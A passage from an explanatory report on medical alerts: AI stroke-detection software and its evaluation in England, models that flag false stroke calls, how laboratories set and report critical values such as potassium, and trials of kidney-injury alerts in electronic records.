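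Before-and-after studies elsewhere have found faster treatment. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* covers 970 thrombectomy patients in western Sweden, where the adjusted median time from CT to groin puncture fell from 47 minutes to 35 after doctors began using Brainomix 360 Stroke. *Automated Emergent Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Using Viz.ai Software* pooled 12 studies with 15,595 patients and also found shorter times. But stroke centers are always trying to treat patients faster, so other changes may explain part of the improvement.

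### The English evaluation

The largest evaluation covers all 107 National Health Service (NHS) hospitals in England that admitted stroke patients between 2019 and 2023, with 452,952 patients in total. According to Brainomix's summary of *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England* (Nagaratnam, 2025), 26 of these hospitals took part in an evaluation of the company's software. The share of their stroke patients who had thrombectomy doubled from 2.3% to 4.6%.

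Thrombectomy also became more common at the other hospitals, where the share of stroke patients receiving it rose from 1.6% to 2.6%. If the share at the 26 hospitals had grown at the same rate without the software, it would have reached about 3.7%. The software may therefore account for about nine of the 23 additional thrombectomies per 1,000 stroke patients. This estimate assumes that the share would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both groups, which may not be true because the 26 hospitals were not chosen at random.

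In a second analysis, which compared individual patients, those whose scans the software had analyzed were 57% more likely to have a thrombectomy, according to *NHS AI tool doubles life-saving thrombectomy rates for stroke patients* (Wilkinson, 2025). Doctors may have used the software more often when they already suspected a large clot, which would exaggerate the software's effect.

The biggest gains came in hospitals without a brain imaging specialist on site. At primary stroke centers, which usually have to transfer patients for thrombectomy, use of the software was associated with a 64-minute reduction in the time between arrival and departure, according to NHS England's *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025). This is consistent with the UC Irvine result, because an alert saves the most time where no specialist is already looking at the scan.

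Staff at those hospitals may also be the least able to tell when the software is wrong. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, wrong advice misled inexperienced radiologists far more than very experienced ones. A small hospital can reduce this risk by having a specialist at the receiving center open the images remotely while local staff call the ambulance. This check adds no delay unless it takes longer than the ambulance takes to arrive.

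Faster alerts can't make up for a shortage of staff to perform thrombectomies. Every stroke center in England had AI software by the summer of 2024. Yet according to *Thousands of stroke patients denied life-changing treatment, charity warns* (Rowe, 2026), only 4.8% of stroke patients in England, Wales and Northern Ireland had a thrombectomy in the last three months of 2025, well below the NHS's 10% ambition. Only 17 of England's 24 specialist centers offered the procedure at all hours, so a correct alert at night does little for a patient whose nearest center offers it only during the day.

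### Tools that act before the scan

Hospitals also use the term "stroke alert" for the call that brings the stroke team to a patient with sudden symptoms, before anyone has scanned the brain. Many of these patients turn out to have another condition, such as a seizure or a migraine. ScanNER v2, a model from the Mount Sinai health system in New York, is designed to identify these patients from their notes, vital signs, laboratory results and medical history.

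*Predicting Acute Cerebrovascular Events in Stroke Alerts Using Large-Language Models*, a preprint, tested the model on 16,512 past calls, of which 54.6% were for a real stroke or similar event. The area under the curve was 0.72, the sensitivity 76% and the PPV 68%. Those figures imply roughly these counts:

| | Model predicts a real event | Model predicts a false call |
|---|---|---|
| Real event | 6,850 | 2,160 |
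| Something else | 3,220 | 4,280 |

If a hospital canceled every call that the model classified as false, a third of the canceled calls would be for patients with a stroke or similar event. Some of these patients would miss the chance to get thrombectomy or a clot-dissolving drug, which doctors usually have to give within a few hours.

*Operationalizing AI in Stroke Alerts* (2025) compares two ways to use the model, one favoring sensitivity and the other specificity. One version had a sensitivity of 95%, but using it to cancel calls would still have called off the team for about 450 of the 9,013 real events. With a high-specificity setting, a hospital could instead prioritize patients with positive predictions and give everyone else the normal response. This is much safer, but it would not reduce the number of false calls the team receives.

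Canceling a call removes the normal check, whereas triage-and-notification software adds an alert from a scan to that check. A doctor also has no quick way to verify that a call is false, because the obvious test is a brain scan, which the cancellation would delay.

Other tools work before CT angiography so that the response can start sooner. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Stroke in Emergency Departments* describes a model meant to find strokes that emergency staff might otherwise miss. The model had an area under the curve of 0.88 to 0.92 on records from 13 Pennsylvania hospitals. *Automated detection of hyperdense artery sign on non-contrast CT* proposes an alert based on the plain CT scan, where a clot sometimes appears as a bright artery. Human readers spot this sign only 40% to 65% of the time. With such an alert, staff could start preparing the procedure room or arranging a transfer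 while the patient is still having CT angiography. If the angiogram shows no clot, the false alert will have wasted some preparation but not delayed anyone's diagnosis.

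## Critical laboratory results

A critical laboratory result is so far from normal that the patient may die without prompt treatment. The reason for the alert is clear, so the clinician spends the available time checking whether the number is right and working out what it means for the patient.

### The call from the laboratory

George Lundberg, an American pathologist, introduced the practice of urgently alerting doctors to critical results in a 1972 article, "When to panic over an abnormal value," in MLO, a magazine for laboratory professionals. A "panic value," as laboratories came to call it, is a result that indicates a life-threatening condition that needs prompt action and that a doctor can do something about. If no treatment can help, the laboratory has little reason to interrupt anyone.

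The usual process today has five steps:

1. The analyzer's result crosses a critical limit, the number beyond which staff must notify a clinician urgently, and the laboratory's computer flags it.
2. Laboratory staff check for errors, such as a damaged sample, and may run the test again.
3. They call a clinician who is responsible for the patient.
4. The clinician reads the patient's name and the result back, so that the caller can correct anything they misheard.
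5. The caller records who took the call and when.

Federal rules require laboratories in the United States to immediately alert whoever ordered a test when the result points to an imminently life-threatening condition, and to cover such results in their written procedures. David Alter, who directs clinical chemistry at Emory University Hospital in Atlanta, cites both rules (42 CFR 493.1291(g) and 493.1251(b)(11)). The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals and laboratories, also makes timely reporting a national patient safety goal. Hospitals choose the limits themselves, but they must document that they follow their procedures and evaluate how quickly critical results reach clinicians.

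### A potassium result of 7

Suppose the laboratory calls a ward about a potassium of 7 mmol/L. The doctor first has to consider whether the blood sample was sound.

A narrow needle or rough handling can break enough red blood cells that the potassium they release raises the reading in a healthy person's sample to 7. Laboratories can detect this because the broken cells turn the liquid part of the sample pink or red. Akşit, Zeytinli Aksit and colleagues (2025) report in *Clinicians' perspectives and practices on critical outcomes and their expectations* that the laboratory of a teaching hospital in Izmir, Turkey, rejected high-potassium samples from 48 patients over six months because red cells had broken. It rejected samples from four more patients because someone had apparently poured blood from one tube into another, carrying over an additive that contains potassium and binds calcium.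 Staff could recognize that mistake from the results alone because the samples had extremely high potassium and extremely low calcium.

The laboratory reported 257 critical potassium results, both high and low, in the same period. About one in six potassium alerts was therefore false, and laboratory staff stopped these before they reached a doctor.

Staff cannot settle every case this way. A few broken cells may add only a few tenths to the result, so a patient with a potassium reading of 7 could still have a dangerous level of 6.6. Broken cells can also hide a dangerously low level. If the true level is 2.4, the potassium they release may raise the reading above the lower critical limit, and the laboratory will have no reason to call.

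#### Repeating the test or treating at once

Suppose the laboratory says that some cells had broken, and the doctor thinks there is an even chance that the patient's potassium really is about 7. A heart tracing (ECG) and the patient's previous result can change that estimate a great deal. The next table rests on these invented figures:

- The ECG shows typical changes in 40% of patients whose potassium is truly this high and in 5% of those whose potassium is not.
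- A normal result a few hours earlier, in someone with healthy kidneys, is ten times as common among patients with a false reading as among those with a real one.
- A result of 6.4 the day before, in someone who has since missed dialysis, is ten times as common among patients with a real reading.

| ECG | Previous potassium | Chance that the result is real |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.2, healthy kidneys | 6% |
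| Typical changes | 4.2, healthy kidneys | 44% |
| Normal | 6.4, missed dialysis | 86% |
| Typical changes | 6.4, missed dialysis | 99% |

A normal ECG alone would lower the chance only from 50% to 39%. The previous result is more informative here, and the doctor can find it in the record within seconds.

The doctor then has to decide how likely it must be that the patient's potassium is truly high to justify treatment before a second test. Assume an analyzer on the ward can give a new result in 15 minutes. Treating immediately instead of waiting prevents serious harm in two of every 100 patients whose potassium is truly high. It causes equally serious harm in one of every 200 patients whose potassium is normal, mainly because insulin can lower their blood sugar too far. Using the formula described earlier, the break-even risk is 20%. The first patient in the table should therefore wait for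 the second test, and the other three should get treatment now.

Waiting is more dangerous if the sample has to go to the main laboratory and the result takes an hour. If immediate treatment then prevented harm in eight of every 100 patients with truly high potassium, the break-even risk would fall to about 6%, and the decision for the first patient would be close. A faster repeat test therefore makes it safer to check first. However, many ward analyzers cannot detect broken cells, so a second badly drawn sample could give the same wrong result.

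Doctors can also retest and treat at the same time. Because calcium doesn't lower potassium, a doctor who sees changes on the ECG can draw a new sample, give calcium and prepare the insulin while waiting for the result. If the doctor draws the second sample after the insulin has started to work, a normal result could mean either that the first result was wrong or that the treatment succeeded.

Akşit and colleagues asked 321 clinicians at two Turkish hospitals what they would do after a call about a critical result of any kind. Half (49.8%) said they would treat the patient and then repeat the test, 19.6% would ask for a new sample, and 12.2% would simply treat. Most of the others said it depended on factors such as the patient's condition or the type of test. For potassium, the most common answer has the drawback just described, unless the doctor takes the repeat sample before treating.

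### How hospitals choose their limits

Few hospitals have trial evidence for where to set a critical limit. *The effect of laboratory critical value reporting on patient management* describes a large hospital in Bangkok where pathologists and clinicians discuss the limits every one to two years, because accrediting organizations have not agreed on any. Turkey's health ministry published national limits in 2018. A hospital can also make exceptions for particular patients. For example, a kidney clinic whose patients often have high potassium might ask the laboratory to call only about results above a higher limit.

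Shah, Dohner and colleagues (2025), in *Visualization of Critical Limits and Critical Values Facilitates Interpretation*, compared the lists of critical results at 50 major American medical centers with surveys from the early 1990s. The median list had 72 tests. The median lower limit for platelets, the cell fragments that help blood clot, had fallen from 30 to 20 billion per liter, so the count must now be lower before laboratories call a clinician.

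The lower limit for glucose had moved the other way, from 45 to 50 mg/dL, which produces more calls. But it is still below 54, the level at which the American Diabetes Association says low blood sugar begins to impair the brain and needs immediate action. At a hospital with a limit of 50, the laboratory doesn't have to call about a patient at 52. Shah and colleagues suggest that hospitals may be setting the limit partly to control the number of calls.

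Limits also differ widely between hospitals. *Critical Decision Thresholds for Urgent Physician Notification of Point-of-Care Testing Results* (2026) examines lists from 417 American hospitals. Their upper limits for the INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots, ranged from 3 to 8. Doctors usually keep the INR between 2 and 3 in patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, so a laboratory with a limit of 3 would call about patients barely above the target range. A laboratory with a limit of 8 would not call about an INR of 4, although the odds of bleeding in the brain are already almost nine times as high at that level as in the normal treatment range.

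The paper is mainly about bedside tests, which nurses run on small devices next to the patient. Only 94 of the 417 hospitals listed critical limits for these tests. Of the 73 that had a lower limit for bedside glucose, 51 set it below 54. Hospitals that listed potassium limits for both bedside and laboratory tests used the same limits for both. A nurse who runs a bedside test sees the result immediately but may still need a doctor to order treatment. If the hospital lists no limit, the nurse has to decide when to call the doctor.

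Campbell, Georgiou and colleagues searched for better evidence in a 2016 systematic review, *What alert thresholds should be used to identify critical risk results*. They published a correction in 2017, so laboratories should use the corrected version. This evidence is hard to collect. Researchers can measure how many patients die at each potassium level, but a high death rate does not show that a phone call would have saved anyone, because many dying patients have abnormal results that are a consequence of their illness, not its cause. To test a limit directly, a hospital would have to withhold some calls at random, which it could justify only for results close to the current limit, where doctors already disagree about whether to call.

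### How moving a limit changes the number of calls

The laboratory in Izmir reported 4,899 critical results in six months, or about 27 a day. Its lower limit for platelets was 40, twice the American median, and low platelet counts accounted for 1,192 of the calls. If half of those results were between 20 and 40, lowering the limit to 20 would eliminate about three calls a day. But the laboratory would then not call about a patient with a count of 25 who is due for surgery that afternoon.

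Raising the lower glucose limit from 50 to 54 would add much less work. The laboratory reported about one low glucose result a day. Even if the new limit increased that number by half, staff would make only one extra call every two days.

Shortening the list may not reduce calls much either. The eight drugs and toxins on the Izmir list, such as digoxin and alcohol, together produced 12 of the 4,899 results. A laboratory that wants fewer calls should start with the tests whose results most often cross the limits, especially in patients for whom such results are expected.

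He, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *Distribution and Hospital Information System Acknowledgment Timeliness of Critical Value Reports* that their hospital in Nantong, China, sent 53,639 electronic notifications of critical results in 2023. About 19% were for white cell, neutrophil and platelet counts from the hematology ward. Leukemia and chemotherapy routinely push these counts far out of range, so the ward's doctors probably already expected many of these results. The hospital could set different limits for that ward, or notify staff only when a count has changed sharply since the last test.

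Skipping repeat calls about the same problem would also reduce the number of calls, but clinicians may not want that. The Izmir laboratory does not have to call again when a result stays critical, yet 86% of the clinicians in the Turkish survey said they wanted a call each time. Fewer of them thought calls were unnecessary for potassium (4%) than for phosphorus (22%).

### How quickly the result reaches a clinician

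*Critical insights*, a study of a hematology laboratory, cites a survey of 121 institutions in which staff took an average of about four minutes to notify someone after identifying a critical result. The recipient read the result back in 96% of calls, and in 89% the first recipient was a licensed health care provider. In Izmir, the median notification time was seven minutes. Both times are well within the 30 minutes that Croatia's *National recommendations of the Working Group for Postanalytics* allow after the laboratory releases the report.

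The call is only a small part of the delay. At the 121 institutions, the median time from drawing the blood to notifying someone was 56 minutes, most of which passed before the laboratory knew that the result was critical. Cutting the call from four minutes to one would save three minutes, while a bedside test could save most of an hour. The delay can be much longer if the paperwork is incomplete. At a South African hospital, samples whose request forms didn't give the patient's location took 262 minutes to get through the laboratory, longer than those from any inpatient ward, according to *Challenges with communication of critical laboratory results in a resource-limited setting*.

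#### Replacing the phone call with a message

Electronic messages can reach clinicians faster than phone calls. In Nantong, the median time from sending the result to the first acknowledgment was 35 seconds, and staff acknowledged 94.6% of notifications within 15 minutes. These figures are not directly comparable with the phone times, because an acknowledgment may be only a click. The study by He and colleagues has no consistent data on what staff did next and includes no conclusions about patient safety.

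The hematology ward, which received the most notifications, also acknowledged them fastest, after a median of 21 seconds. The staff may have been well organized, or they may have got used to clicking on results they expected, which would be a sign of alert fatigue.

The slowest responses are a greater concern for patient safety than the median response time. Staff took more than an hour to acknowledge 536 notifications, 201 of them in the emergency department. About 5% of potassium notifications, or roughly 114, went unacknowledged for more than 15 minutes. A hospital that stops phoning in critical results therefore needs a backup, such as an automatic request for laboratory staff to call if nobody responds within five minutes.

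Researchers have to measure the time until treatment to find out whether automation helps patients. Aponte, Shemesh and colleagues (2025) focus on this interval in *Accelerating time from result to clinical action*, which examines an automated reporting system in an emergency department. In an older randomized trial at a Boston hospital, automatically paging the doctor cut the median time until someone ordered an appropriate treatment from 1.6 hours to one hour, but patients' results did not return to safe levels significantly sooner.

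Of the clinicians in the Turkish survey who considered notification necessary, 45% preferred a text message alone, 41% wanted both a message and a call, and 11% wanted only a call. A text leaves a written record and doesn't interrupt a procedure, but the sender can't tell whether the doctor has understood it, and the doctor can't ask the laboratory whether the sample looked damaged. For a potassium of 7, the answer may determine the treatment, so the message should at least state whether the laboratory found broken cells.

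### Alerts for kidney injury

Some laboratory alerts flag a change over time instead of a single dangerous value. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that often causes no symptoms, and doctors record it in fewer than half of the hospital patients who have it. Software can detect it by comparing the patient's blood level of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, with earlier results.

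Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested such an alert in 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. The alert fired if creatinine rose by 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours or reached 1.5 times its lowest level of the previous week. For a random half of the patients, a pop-up appeared whenever someone who could write orders opened the chart. The pop-up stopped for 48 hours once that person agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis. For the other patients, the software recorded the alerts without showing them. Including those that weren't shown, the software generated 226,316 alerts, or about 38 per patient.

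Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with visible alerts had died, needed dialysis or developed more severe kidney injury, compared with 20.9% of the others. Results differed greatly between hospitals. In the table, a relative risk above 1 means patients did worse with the alerts.

| | Relative risk with alerts | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Death, dialysis or worse kidney injury, all six hospitals | 1.02 | 0.93 to 1.13 |
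| Death, four teaching hospitals | 0.89 | 0.74 to 1.06 |
| Death, two non-teaching hospitals | 1.82 | 1.22 to 2.72 |

At the non-teaching hospitals, 59 patients (15.6%) died with the alerts and 33 (8.6%) without them. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. Before the alerts began at these hospitals, the researchers had also decided to compare results between hospitals. But they grouped the hospitals by teaching status only after seeing the results, which makes a misleading pattern more likely.

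It is also hard to see how the alerts could have caused so many deaths. Across all six hospitals, 38.4% of patients with alerts had an order for intravenous fluids within a day, compared with 34.8% of those without. That difference of less than four percentage points could hardly have added seven points to the death rate, although treatment may have changed more at the non-teaching hospitals. Wilson suggested that doctors might have given too much fluid or become distracted, but said, "We don't have one clear culprit," according to Medical Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021).

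The lack of an overall benefit is easier to explain, because kidney injury has many causes and no single proven treatment. A doctor could confirm the rise in creatinine in seconds and still not know what to do about it. The alert therefore did not meet Lundberg's second condition nearly as well as a high potassium result does.

Later trials gave doctors more specific advice. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) tested alerts that named drugs the patient was taking that could harm the kidneys or affect their recovery. Among 5,060 patients, doctors stopped at least one of these drugs within a day for 61% of those with alerts and 56% of those without. The share who died, needed dialysis or got worse was 23.1% with alerts and 25.3% without, a difference that could be due to chance. *Automated Electronic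 Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested an alert combined with a set of recommended care steps in 2,208 patients at a hospital in Nanjing, China. Doctors diagnosed and treated kidney injury more often, but the patients did no better.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients, including these three trials. The alerts made no clear difference to deaths overall (relative risk 0.96, margin of error 0.89 to 1.03). The researchers did not compare teaching and non-teaching hospitals, so the earlier finding remains unexplained.

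Kidney injury was 9% less likely to get worse with alerts, although the randomized trials and the weaker studies disagreed. Dialysis was 16% more common with alerts, perhaps because doctors started it sooner or because kidney specialists saw more of the patients. Patients with alerts were also 25% less likely to receive anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, which can damage injured kidneys. A doctor can quickly review advice to avoid these drugs by checking whether the patient is taking one and whether another painkiller would do.
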